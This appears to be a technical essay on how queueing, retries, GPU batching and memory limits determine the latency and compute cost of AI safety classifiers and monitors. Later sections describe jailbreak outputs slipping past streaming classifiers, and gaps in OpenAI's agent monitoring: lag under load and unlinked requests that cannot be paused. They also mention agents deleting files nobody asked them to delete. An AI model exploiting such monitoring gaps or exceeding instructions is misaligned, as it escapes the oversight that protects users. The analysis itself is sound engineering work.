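People and programs do send requests again, though, when an answer doesn't come or when a filter blocks it. If a fraction r of all attempts leads to another attempt, each original request produces

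1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

attempts on average. With r at 0.05%, the load rises by 0.05%. On a single server that was 90% busy, the average time per attempt goes up by less than half a percent. With r at 5%, the load rises by 5.3% and the average time nearly doubles. If the server was 95% busy, a retry rate of 5% uses up the last of its capacity.

These figures assume that every attempt takes as much work as a normal request, which overstates the load if the filter blocks a prompt before the model starts on it. They also assume that r stays fixed, which is reasonable for wrongly blocked prompts because a filter's error rate doesn't depend on how busy the server is. These retries increase the load by a constant proportion, and the queue settles at a new length.

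Timeouts are more dangerous, because r then depends on the delay. Many programs resend a request if no answer arrives within a set time. A longer queue causes more requests to time out, and each resent request lengthens the queue further.

*Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse* (Brooker, 2023) simulates a server that takes 0.1 milliseconds on average for 999 requests in a thousand and 10 milliseconds for the remaining one. The server is busy 80% of the time, and slow requests cause short queues that always drain. When clients repeat any request that takes longer than 15 milliseconds, the queue grows without limit. Such a rule can look harmless because 15 milliseconds is more than fifteen times the server's own 99th percentile.

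A safety filter on that server would make every queue somewhat longer and push more requests past the 15 milliseconds. The resulting harm depends at least as much on the retry rule as on the filter, and measuring the filter alone doesn't capture the retry rule's effect.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Feedback can keep a system overloaded after the original problem has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, named this a metastable failure. A temporary trigger, such as a surge of users, pushes the system into overload. A feedback loop, such as retries, then creates enough extra work to keep it there after the trigger has passed.

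*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that can handle ten requests per second and normally receives five. Clients give up on a request after 5 seconds and try again up to five times. The researchers raised the arrival rate to 15 per second for ten minutes, then returned it to five. The server recovered when its queue could hold only 35 requests, but with room for 150 it did not recover during the remaining half hour, even though the clients' original requests took up only half its capacity.

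A shorter queue appears to protect the server by keeping waits within the client's timeout. At ten requests per second, a queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so by the time the server reaches a request, the client has given up and sent another. The server stays busy with answers that nobody is waiting for. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, which is within the timeout, so answers arrive in time to stop the retries. A filter that made each request take 50% longer would raise that wait to 5.25 seconds, and the shorter queue would probably no longer prevent retries.

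Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) show in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* how narrow the margin can be on real machines. They sent about 6,200 requests per second to a database running on three servers, with a 3-second timeout and up to four retries, and briefly reduced the main server's processing power.

- A cut of 78% for ten seconds caused a short dip, and the database recovered.
- A cut of 80% for ten seconds caused a collapse that lasted for the rest of the 500-second run. Clients were sending around 20,000 requests per second, and the database completed about 600.
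- A cut of 80% for nine seconds did no lasting damage.
- With about 30% less traffic, the database also survived the cut of 80% for ten seconds.

Such failures happen outside laboratories too. Huang and colleagues identified 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, though some of the reports lacked the detail to confirm them, and added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public ones. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were metastable. The sample is weak evidence of how common the problem is, since companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents. Isaacs and colleagues list an OpenAI outage that affected ChatGPT and its programming interface among the widely reported recent examples.

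Huang and colleagues also proved some simple conditions under which a system is safe. A surge smaller than the spare capacity can't start a metastable failure. And if retries can multiply the load by at most w, a system that normally runs below 1/w of its capacity will always recover once the trigger has gone. A limit of two retries means at most three attempts per request, so recovery is guaranteed only if the normal load is below a third of capacity. Few operators would want to leave that much capacity unused, and most systems that run above a third are fine on most days.

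A filter on shared machines reduces both margins. Suppose a service can complete 100 requests per second and receives 80. A filter that adds 10% to the work lowers capacity to about 91, so the surge the service can absorb without overload shrinks from 20 requests per second to 11. If each request can be retried at most twice, the load that is guaranteed to be safe falls from 33 requests per second to 30.

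Switching on a filter for everyone at once could trigger a metastable overload. Huang and colleagues list the deployment of inefficient code among the events that reduce capacity, and about 45% of the triggers they found came from engineers' mistakes in configuration or deployment. Turning the filter off would end an ordinary overload, but in a metastable one the retries would continue, and the operator would also have to reject part of the traffic or add capacity. More than 55% of the incidents in their survey ended with some form of reduced load.

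### Users who wait for an answer before sending again

All the formulas above assume an open system, in which requests keep coming however slow the service gets. In a closed system, a fixed number of users each send a request, wait for the answer, and pause to think before sending another. With 50 users, the system can never hold more than 50 requests, because users don't send new ones while they wait.

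This limits how much delay a filter can add. Suppose ten users share one server and never pause between requests. The server is always busy, and by Little's law the average time from request to answer is exactly ten service times. A filter that adds 10% to the service time therefore adds only 10% to that average, and each user completes 9% fewer requests per hour. An open system at full utilisation would have no stable average.

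Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter compared open and closed systems in *Open Versus Closed*, using web servers, a database and an auction site. At the same utilisation, average response times could be more than ten times as long in the open system as in the closed one. When service times varied widely, a closed system with 1,000 users was still much faster than an open one. In Brooker's simulation of the server with occasional slow requests, 99th-percentile latency was below 1 millisecond with a single client that waits for each answer and above 25 milliseconds with open arrivals.

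The difference also affects load tests. The easiest test program to write sends a request, waits for the answer, records the time and repeats. This is a closed system with one user. When the server stalls, the program stops sending requests, so it never records the ones real users would have sent in the meantime. Most of the standard load generators that Schroeder and colleagues examined were closed. A filter test with a fixed number of simulated users can therefore show only a modest slowdown on a fully busy machine, even though the same filter can cause much longer waits when users arrive independently.

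Real services lie in between. New users arrive regardless of the queue, but each one usually waits for an answer before asking the next question. Schroeder and colleagues call this a partly open system. They found that, as a rule of thumb, it behaves like an open system when users make up to about five requests per visit and like a closed one when they make about ten or more, although the second threshold ranged from 5 to 20 depending on how much service times varied.

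By that rule, a service used by AI agents may be closer to a closed system than one used by people who ask a single question, because an agent normally needs the model's reply before it can take its next step. One sample that Zou and colleagues used had about 33,000 requests in 2,552 sessions, or about 13 per session. But this holds only while agents wait for each reply. An agent that times out after 30 seconds and resends its request adds load just when the service is slowest. Operators can enforce the limit themselves by capping how many requests each customer may have in progress, and Brooker writes that almost all stable production systems cap either concurrent requests or the rate of arrivals.

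## How a language model server differs from a simple queue

The formulas so far assume a server that finishes one request before it starts the next. A GPU running a language model works on dozens of requests at once, so extra work from a safety filter usually slows down all the answers in progress before it makes new requests wait in a queue.

### How requests share a GPU

The server works in short steps. Each step is one pass through the model and adds one token to every answer in progress. Suppose 50 answers are in progress when a new request arrives with a 1,000-token prompt.

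1. The server completes the step in progress. The new request can't join until then.
2. Requests that have just received their last token leave, which frees the memory they used.
3. The scheduler admits the new request if there is room for it.
4. The next step processes the new prompt along with one token for each of the other requests. The results for the prompt go into the KV cache, so that later steps don't have to process the prompt again.
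5. The new request then receives one token per step like the rest, and its part of the KV cache grows by one token each time.

Everyone in the batch waits for the whole step. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, estimated what a step costs from latency measurements. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on an H100 GPU, their figures give

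step time in milliseconds = 6.68 + 0.0201 × tokens processed + 0.0000552 × cached tokens read.

A step takes 6.8 milliseconds with one request that has 1,000 tokens in the cache and 10.4 milliseconds with 50 such requests, so the server produces 50 times as many tokens in about one and a half times as long. But a step that also processes a 1,000-token prompt takes about 31 milliseconds, so all 50 users wait three times as long for their next token. Many servers reduce this delay with chunked prefill, which spreads a long prompt over several steps. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) reports a similar straight-line relationship for step time on an H800 GPU.

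When a filter lengthens a step, it delays every request in the batch. New requests queue only when the batch is full, either because the KV cache has no room left or because the batch has reached the operator's limit on requests.

### Measuring the delay

Operators use separate measures for the start of an answer, the rest of it, and the service as a whole.

- Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first token of the answer. It includes the wait for admission and the prefill.
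- Time per output token is the average gap between the tokens after that. If the first of 201 tokens arrives after 0.5 seconds and the last after 4.5, it is 4 / 200 = 0.02 seconds, or 20 milliseconds.
- Goodput is the number of requests per second that the service completes within its latency target. A service that completes 20 requests per second, 5 of them too late, has a goodput of 15.

A filter doesn't reduce a server's capacity if the highest achievable goodput stays the same. Some researchers weight requests by size when measuring goodput. *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026) uses prompt length, so one late 10,000-token prompt counts as much as a hundred late 100-token prompts.

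*PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) measured waiting and processing separately on a recent version of vLLM. The median time to first token was 42 milliseconds with one request at a time and 759 milliseconds with 32 in progress at once. Those 32 requests waited an average of 154 milliseconds for admission, about a fifth of the median time to first token, and their average prefill took 11 times as long as with one request. In a different test with evenly spaced requests, the wait stayed below 0.1 milliseconds at up to 16 requests per second.

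Not every server slows down this way. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) tested TensorRT-LLM, another serving program, on eight machines. Requests began to queue at a load of about 3 per second, but the time per output token stayed close to 163 milliseconds at every load. Measuring only generation speed would therefore have missed the queueing delay.

The operator's choice of batch size partly determines which delay users see. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that larger batches shorten the wait for admission but slow each token. If memory runs out during generation, the server has to interrupt some requests to make room for others.

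### Why the same operations can be cheap or expensive

An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations per second and read up to 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, according to Ramani and Tantawi. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB in 16-bit form, so reading it once takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. Running one token through it takes about 16 billion operations, or 0.016 milliseconds of arithmetic.

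In a decode step for 50 requests, the GPU reads the whole model but does only 0.8 milliseconds of arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle for most of the step. In prefill, the GPU also reads the model once, but a 2,000-token prompt keeps the arithmetic units busy for at least 32 milliseconds.

Suppose a filter adds a trillion operations, about 1 millisecond of arithmetic, on data the GPU has already loaded. During prefill, the step takes about a millisecond longer. During decode, the filter might add almost nothing, because its operations could run while the GPU waits for data.

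Operations that need their own data can take longer even when there are far fewer of them. An 8-billion-parameter classifier on the same GPU needs only 16 billion operations to generate a single token, about a sixtieth of the trillion. But the GPU also has to read the classifier's 16 GB of weights, which takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, almost five times as long as the trillion operations.

Chunked prefill processes pieces of prompts during decode steps, so it gives some idea of how much of the idle arithmetic capacity is usable in practice. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) compared vLLM with SGLang, a similar program that was already using chunked prefill. On a nearly full server, SGLang completed 22% more requests per second. Turning on chunked prefill in vLLM cut the gap to below 5%. But vLLM's time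 per output token rose from 112 to 125 milliseconds, so the extra work slowed decode steps by only about 12%.

### How much memory a classifier takes from users

The KV cache for Llama-3.1-8B takes 128 KiB per token, or half a gigabyte for a prompt of 4,096 tokens.

A model with 14 billion parameters in 16-bit form needs 28 GB of memory, because each parameter takes two bytes. On an 80 GB GPU, that leaves 52 GB for the KV cache and everything else. Adding an 8-billion-parameter classifier to the same GPU takes another 16 GB and leaves 36 GB, so about 31% fewer requests of a given length fit at once.

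Qwen2.5-14B, for example, has 48 layers. For each token, each layer stores a key and a value for 8 attention heads, with 128 numbers in each and two bytes per number:

2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 196,608 bytes per token.

A request with 4,000 tokens needs about 0.79 GB, so 66 fit in memory without the classifier and 45 with it. The loss of capacity is somewhat larger in practice because serving programs keep some memory in reserve. vLLM uses 90% of the GPU's memory by default. That would leave 44 GB for requests without the classifier and 28 GB with it, a loss of 36%.

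Throughput falls proportionally less than the number of requests in a batch, because smaller batches have shorter steps. By Ramani and Tantawi's figures for this model, a decode step takes about 35 milliseconds with 66 such requests and 27 milliseconds with 45. The GPU therefore generates about 1,890 tokens per second without the classifier (66 requests) and 1,660 with it (45 requests), a drop of 12%, not counting the classifier's own computation. This estimate is rough for a full GPU because their tests were run at light to moderate load.

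The lost memory causes no delay if the service never has more than 45 of these requests in progress, but it creates a queue if there are 60.

Many requests to AI agents start with the same instructions, which the server can store once. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that a 24 GB GPU running Llama-3.1-8B can hold at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens, or 139 if 90% of each prompt is shared. Sharing would similarly raise both numbers in the 14-billion-parameter example, but the classifier would still reduce the number of requests that fit by about 31%.

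### What recent queueing models prove

An early question for an operator is how many requests per second the KV cache can support. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, answer it by adding up the memory a request occupies at every step until it finishes. For example, a request might have a 1,024-token prompt, processed in two chunks of 512, and a 500-token answer. It occupies 512 tokens of cache in the first step, 1,024 in the second, then 1,025, 1,026 and so on up to 1,524, for a total of g = 638,786.

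If the cache holds M tokens and a step takes b seconds, the highest sustainable rate is

μ = M / (b × average g).

With the measured values of 131,000 tokens and 0.0372 seconds, this gives 5.5 requests per second. Doubling the answer length lowers the rate to 2.3, less than half, because a longer answer takes up more memory and occupies it for longer.

Nie and colleagues prove that the queue grows without limit if requests arrive faster than μ, whatever the scheduler does. They also prove that the system is stable at rates below μ(1 − δ), where δ is the fraction of the cache that the largest possible request would fill, as long as the scheduler admits waiting requests whenever they fit. In their main test, δ was only 2.4%. Their queueing model assumes that all steps take equally long, requests are small compared with the cache, and moving a request's cache off the GPU adds no overhead.

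On an A100 GPU running vLLM and an 8-billion-parameter model, the formula predicted 3.26 requests per second and Nie and colleagues measured 3.39. For most other mixes of prompt and answer lengths, the gap was also between 2% and 9%. At 3 requests per second, usually no more than five requests were waiting, while at 5 per second the queue grew steadily. The comparison mainly tests the memory part of the formula, because the step time came from measurements on the same kinds of requests.

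The formula still overestimated capacity when prompts were on average twice as long as answers. It predicted 3.96 requests per second, but the GPU managed only 3.65. An operator who relied on the prediction and ran the service at 3.8 would have had a growing queue. The 8% error is also larger than the share of capacity that a lightweight filter uses, so an operator can't use the formula to tell whether a nearly full server has room for one.

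Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, prove a similar limit for any scheduling policy. If λ requests arrive per step, with prompts of l tokens and answers of o tokens, no policy can be stable when

λ × average of (l × o + o(o + 1)/2) > M.

The expression in brackets is the least memory, summed over all steps, that a request needs to finish. One step can supply at most M, so if the requests arriving per step need more than that, the unfinished work keeps growing. Better scheduling therefore can't fully make up for memory that a filter takes away. The model leaves out prefill's compute time.

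Dong and Cao also propose limiting how many requests start in each step, so that their memory use doesn't peak at the same time. They prove that this keeps the system stable if the limit is above the arrival rate and the admitted requests still fit in memory. Their evidence that the policy works well comes from simulations. The description of the first simulation implies that five requests of each of three types arrive per step. If so, they need 20,300 units of memory, but the cache has only 16,492. By the paper's theorem, no policy would be stable under that load, so the simulation compares policies under overload and doesn't test the stability guarantee.

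Neither model allows requests to share cached prompts, so both would underestimate capacity for many AI agents.

In January 2026, Ozbas and Bastopcu published a model of a server that answers one question at a time. The model does not include memory, and the server is stable at any utilisation below 100%. Assuming that each extra reasoning token improves accuracy by less than the one before, they prove that exactly one division of reasoning tokens among question types best balances accuracy and delay. They also study the result in simulations.

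A simple queue model is useful for a server that takes one request at a time, but it greatly underestimates the capacity of a GPU that batches requests. By Ramani and Tantawi's figures, an H100 running Llama-3.1-8B would need 3.4 seconds to process a 1,000-token prompt and generate a 500-token answer if it handled that request alone, or about 0.3 requests per second. With up to 256 requests in a batch, the same GPU could complete almost 13 per second.

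*GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) uses the one-at-a-time model only for prefill. Each job in the queue is the processing of one prompt, and generation happens in a shared batch. This is more realistic because a long prompt can keep the arithmetic units busy by itself. A few very long prompts can therefore delay the first token for every request behind them, as the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula predicts.

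### Where the simple formula still works

Patel, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Delay*, model a server on which up to k requests share the GPU equally and the rest wait in line. They assume random arrivals, exponentially distributed amounts of work, and a total processing speed that doesn't depend on how many requests are sharing. The number of requests in the system then follows exactly the M/M/1 formula. By Little's law, so does the average time from arrival to completion. Only the split between waiting and processing changes, because the average wait for admission becomes

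W = ρᵏ / (μ − λ),

where λ is the arrival rate, μ is the highest rate the server can complete and ρ = λ/μ.

The table compares a server that handles one request at a time with one that shares its capacity among up to 25 requests at once. Times are in units of 1/μ, the average time between completed requests when the server is full.

| Utilisation | Wait, one at a time | Wait, up to 25 sharing | Arrival to completion, either way |
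|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 95% | 19 | 5.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 99 | 78 | 100 |

At 80% utilisation, letting requests share the GPU removes almost all the wait for admission, but answers take just as long overall because each request gets only part of the GPU. At 95% utilisation, a filter that adds 1% to the work still raises the total time by 25%, as it did on the simple server, and raises the wait for admission by 60%.

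Patel and colleagues compared their formula with measured delays for a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on an H100. The measurements closely matched the prediction for k = 25, and an average of 25.7 requests were active, but this comparison covers only one model on one GPU. The assumption of constant total speed also fails on a quiet server, where a single request can't use the whole GPU, so the formula underestimates delays there.

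The same shape appears in the speed of generation. Ramani and Tantawi show that, as long as the batch has room, the average step time is approximately

α / (1 − λw),

where α is the fixed time per step and w is the total work that one request adds over its lifetime. This is the M/M/1 formula with α in place of the service time. For Llama-3.1-8B, α is 6.68 milliseconds, and a request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer adds about 65 milliseconds of work. If a filter adds 5% to that work, the average step goes from 9.9 to 10.1 milliseconds at 5 requests per second, an increase of 2%. At 10 requests per second, it goes from 18.9 to 20.8, an increase of 10%.

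Their full model predicted the time between tokens with an average error of about 5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 8% for Qwen2.5-14B, and the time to first token with errors of 14% and 16%. They left out the highest loads, where a filter would add the most delay. They also note that real requests arrive in bursts, which makes waits longer than the model predicts.

### Measured latency at rising request rates

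*Inference for Reasoning Models* includes a test of vLLM 0.23, a version from 2026, running an 8-billion-parameter model. Each request had 256 input and 128 output tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports these times to first token:

| Requests sent per second | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67 ms | 80 ms |
| 16 | 74 ms | 88 ms |
| 64 | 84 ms | 124 ms |

A sixteenfold increase in traffic raised the median by only a quarter and the 99th percentile by about half. The server was probably keeping up even at 64 requests per second, although it completed only 31 per second in that test. Each test had just 200 requests, and at all three rates the run lasted about 3 seconds longer than it should have taken to send them, probably because the last few requests needed about 3 seconds to finish. If so, the table covers only the range where delay rises slowly with traffic.

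*LLMRunner* (2026) also found that response time rose gently for short prompts, from about 300 milliseconds per complete answer at 30 requests per second to about 500 at 120. With longer prompts, the server reached its limit at about 53 requests per second.

Delay rises much faster as the server nears its limit. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) measured a median time to first token of 91 milliseconds with 200 simultaneous users of vLLM on an A100, and 12 seconds with 500. It tested no loads in between, so the steep rise could begin anywhere from 200 to 500 users.

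Anwar and Keshvadi tested versions of vLLM and SGLang that are now old, and found that as load rises, delays grow first for the slowest requests. When the rate went from 0.72 to 1.68 requests per second, SGLang's median time to first token rose from 0.5 to 1.1 seconds, but its 95th percentile rose from 1.3 to 17.8 seconds. These rates are low because the tests used a small GPU and long prompts.

At 1.68 requests per second, SGLang kept up. vLLM, with chunked prefill turned on, completed about 4% fewer requests and fell behind. Its median time to first token was 12 times as long, roughly 12 seconds compared with 1. The two programs differ in other ways, such as which waiting request they admit first, but Anwar and Keshvadi show that the missing 4% is enough to explain most of the gap. If a server completes a fraction d fewer requests than arrive, the backlog grows steadily, and a request that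 arrives halfway through a test of length L waits about

d / (1 − d) × L / 2.

With d at 4.4% and a ten-minute test, the formula gives 14 seconds. Across seven runs, its predictions averaged 1.6 times the measured values, mainly because the simulated agents waited for earlier replies before sending more requests.

A filter that took 4% of a nearly full server's capacity could have a similar effect. The measured delay would depend on the length of the test as much as on the filter, because a twenty-minute run would show about twice the wait of a ten-minute one.

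## Separate classifiers: in series, in parallel and in stages

A classifier that shares a GPU with the model it protects slows the answers in progress there, so an operator may run it on separate machines, where it has its own queue. Whether users notice that queue depends on what must wait for the classifier's result: the start of the model's work, the first word on the screen, every later piece of the answer, or nothing.

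### Before the model starts

Suppose every prompt goes first to a classifier that handles one prompt at a time and takes 20 milliseconds on average. The model starts only once the classifier has cleared the prompt. By the formula for a simple server, T = S / (1 − ρ), the average prompt spends this long at the classifier, including waiting:

- 40 milliseconds when the classifier is half busy, at 25 prompts per second
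- 200 milliseconds when it is 90% busy, at 45 prompts per second
- 400 milliseconds when it is 95% busy, at 47.5 prompts per second

Going from 200 to 400 milliseconds takes only 2.5 more prompts per second, or about 6% more traffic.

Putting a classifier in front of the model doesn't change the model's own queue. When requests arrive at a simple server at random, they also leave it at random and at the same average rate, a result called Burke's theorem. So the model receives the same kind of traffic as before, slightly later, and the user's average wait is the sum of the average waits at the classifier and the model.

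A second classifier machine removes most of the delay. If two machines share the queue, the average falls to 25 milliseconds at 45 prompts per second and 26 at 47.5. A second copy of a small classifier costs far less than a second copy of the protected model. Batching, or processing several requests at once, also reduces the delay. In Pal and colleagues' load test, Uber's filter took a median of 25 milliseconds at 50 requests per second. Uber's filter probably uses batching, because a machine that handled randomly arriving requests one at a time, at 19 milliseconds each, would have been about 95% busy and many times slower.

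An output classifier that needs the complete answer delays users much more, even on an idle system. For example, if a 500-token answer starts after half a second and continues at 20 milliseconds per token, the user can start reading after half a second without the classifier but must wait about 10.5 seconds with it. The check takes only 20 milliseconds of that time, and the rest is spent generating the answer.

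### While the model is working

An input classifier can also run while the model processes the prompt. The operator holds the first token until the classifier returns its result, so the user waits for whichever of the two finishes later.

Suppose the model always needs 300 milliseconds to produce its first token. If the classifier runs on a simple server, the time a request spends there follows an exponential distribution with a mean of T milliseconds. The classifier then finishes after the model with probability e^(−300/T), and it adds an average delay of T × e^(−300/T) milliseconds across all users.

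| Classifier utilisation | Delay added in series | Requests delayed in parallel | Average delay added in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 ms | 0.06% | 0.02 ms |
| 90% | 200 ms | 22% | 45 ms |
| 95% | 400 ms | 47% | 189 ms |

At half load, a classifier running in parallel with the model adds almost no delay for users. At 95% load, running in parallel removes only about half the delay. The classifier does the same amount of work in series and in parallel, but in parallel the model also starts on prompts that the classifier then blocks.

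The filters in *HE-Guardrail* added no latency because they only had to finish before the model released its complete answer to an encrypted prompt. A chat service that shows each token as it arrives needs their results much earlier.

The three filters in that test used very different amounts of memory. Llama Guard, which ran separately on the second GPU, needed about 140 GiB. GradSafe, which examines the model's gradients, needed about 110 GiB, and JBShield, which compares one set of activations with stored references, needed about 5 GiB.

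*HE-Guardrail* left out filters that read the finished answer, because they can't start until generation ends and so always add to the total time.

### Holding back text until a check clears it

A service can still stream an answer if it checks the text in pieces. Suppose the model generates a token every 20 milliseconds, and the operator checks each 25-token piece for 20 milliseconds before releasing it. The answer starts to appear 500 milliseconds later than it would without the filter, because the user waits for 24 more tokens and then the check. It finishes only 20 milliseconds late, because the classifier checks each piece while the model writes the next one.

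If the classifier becomes busy 95% of the time and its average time rises to 400 milliseconds, the first piece appears 880 milliseconds late and the last piece 400 milliseconds late. The delay doesn't accumulate over the answer as long as the classifier processes pieces as fast as they arrive.

Checking an answer in smaller pieces lets the text appear sooner but requires more checks. A 500-token answer split into 25-token pieces needs 20 checks. If each check takes 20 milliseconds of classifier time, a machine that could check 50 complete answers per second can handle only 2.5 per second this way.

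Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, use an output classifier that updates its score at every token. The classifier is a language model trained to predict, from the text so far, whether the full answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the stream stops. The user keeps any text that has already appeared, so the researchers tested how often that text was harmful. They took 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and cut each one off where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the part before the cut was already harmful.

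That test assumes the stream stops immediately. In an earlier trial, a programming error let outside attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A slow classifier could have the same effect if the service shows text without waiting for the verdict. The operator must either delay the text or risk showing harmful text to the user.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a way to delay only some users. Small classifiers monitor the model's activations as it generates. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the stream while a separate check examines the text, then either blocks the answer or resumes. Ordinary requests aren't paused, but a harmless request that looks suspicious must wait for the separate check, including any queue there. OpenAI applies this method to higher-risk uses, and its description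 doesn't include how often streams pause or for how long.

### After the answer has gone out

A monitor adds no delay for users if it runs on its own hardware and doesn't hold up requests or responses. If it falls behind, harmful behaviour continues for longer before anyone stops it.

OpenAI runs a monitor alongside GPT-6 Astra to detect misalignment. The monitor checks the agent's reasoning, its actions and the conversation for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. It can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes".

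Suppose an agent takes an action every 5 seconds. A monitor that responds within 2 seconds can stop the agent before its next action, but one that is a minute behind allows 12 more. Now suppose the monitor can review 100 conversations per second and receives 120 per second for an hour. By the end of the hour, 72,000 conversations are waiting, and a new one waits 12 minutes, during which the agent can take 144 actions. On shared machines where users' requests go first, the monitor falls behind at the busiest times.

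According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the monitoring covers all use of tools by Astra in its external deployment, "with significant compute cost", but OpenAI doesn't say how much compute it uses. The monitoring excludes Chat Completions, an older programming interface that doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through the newer Responses interface can't be linked into one conversation. OpenAI monitors these and can send alerts, but can't automatically pause the agent.

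### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic has published figures for the compute used by several designs of its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological and other weapons. The classifiers are named after their constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content from which language models generate the training examples.

The first prototype used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, and Anthropic considered it costly to run. The improved version used two classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for prompts and one for answers, and added 23.7% to the cost of inference.

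That figure is an estimate from token prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, with an average of N = 19,323 input tokens and M = 607 output tokens. The input classifier reads the N tokens and produces one token as its verdict. The output classifier reads the M tokens and produces none. The overhead is therefore

If Sonnet answers a request with N input tokens and M output tokens, and Haiku then reads all of those tokens and outputs one token as its classification, the ratio of Haiku's cost to Sonnet's is ((N + M) × Haiku's input price + Haiku's price for one output token) / (N × Sonnet's input price + M × Sonnet's output price).

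Haiku then cost $0.80 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, and Sonnet cost $3 and $15. At these prices, the classifiers add about 1.59 cents per exchange to the answer's 6.71 cents, an increase of 23.8%, which is very close to the published figure.

The input classifier accounted for about 97% of the overhead because prompts were 32 times as long as answers. Its share would be lower for a service with short questions and long answers.

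Each classifier reads the user's text inside a fixed template of instructions. Sharma and colleagues assume that the server has already processed and cached this template, so their estimate treats a classifier with 32 worked examples in its template as needing no more compute than one with none. They also count the compute for one check of each complete answer, although the system they describe checks answers as they stream.

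Prices can help compare the computing work done by models whose size Anthropic doesn't publish. They are an imperfect measure because they reflect business decisions as well as GPU time.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared the compute overhead of four designs, with the older two-classifier system set at 100. The table also shows how well each design resisted attackers whom Anthropic paid to find jailbreaks.

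| Design | Relative compute overhead | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier uses more compute than the older system because a Haiku-sized model now reads the answers too, a job that a smaller model used to do. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final design with the exchange classifier. Compared with the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold.

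The 3.5% is a share of the older system's overhead, not of the total cost of inference. If the older system added 23.7%, the last design would add about 0.8%. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". But the system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic charged five times as much per token for Opus 4.0. If the filter costs the same to run for either model, it would add about 5% to the cost of Sonnet.

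All these figures measure compute. Sharma and colleagues list acceptable latency and a quick first token among their design goals, but neither paper's results include a latency measurement, with or without load. Cunningham and colleagues ran the last design on real traffic for a month as a shadow deployment. In such a test, a filter usually examines live requests without its verdicts affecting users, so nobody has to wait for it.

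Readers can't work out the delay from the extra compute alone. The same 1% of extra computation can run on classifier machines that are half busy or on about half as many machines that are nearly full, and users would wait far longer in the second case.

### How a cascade divides the work

A cascade's average cost per request is

c₁ + p × c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and p is the share of requests that the first stage passes on.

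In Anthropic's two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per request as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With the second classifier's compute per request, c₂, as the unit, the average is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433 = 77% of this, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

In the production version, a probe replaces the first classifier. The probe uses close to zero compute and sent 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so the average compute per request falls from 0.433 to about 0.055. This is a 7.9-fold reduction, consistent with the reported figure of about 8.

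The formula fits another comparison less well. It implies that the two-stage cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than running its second stage on everything. Cunningham and colleagues report a 5.4-fold saving in compute over the older exchange classifier. The new second-stage model alone would have given a threefold saving, so the cascade accounts for a factor of only about 1.8. Rounding may explain part of the gap, and the formula also omits any compute used to pass work between stages.

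A cheaper first stage lowers the total cost but makes it more sensitive to p. If p triples, the cost of the two-stage version rises by 46%, from 0.433 to 0.633. The cost of the production version triples to 0.165, because nearly all of it comes from the second stage. The production version is still cheaper, but an operator who planned its capacity from an average month would have much less hardware than the surge requires.

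### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a cascade in which a fast classifier first checks whether text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines whether the text gives dangerous help and whether the user may see it. The system covers all production traffic for the reasoning versions of GPT-5.

OpenAI extended the two tiers to cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, and it scans all conversations. The first tier now includes classifiers that read the model's activations, and any first-tier classifier can send text to the second tier.

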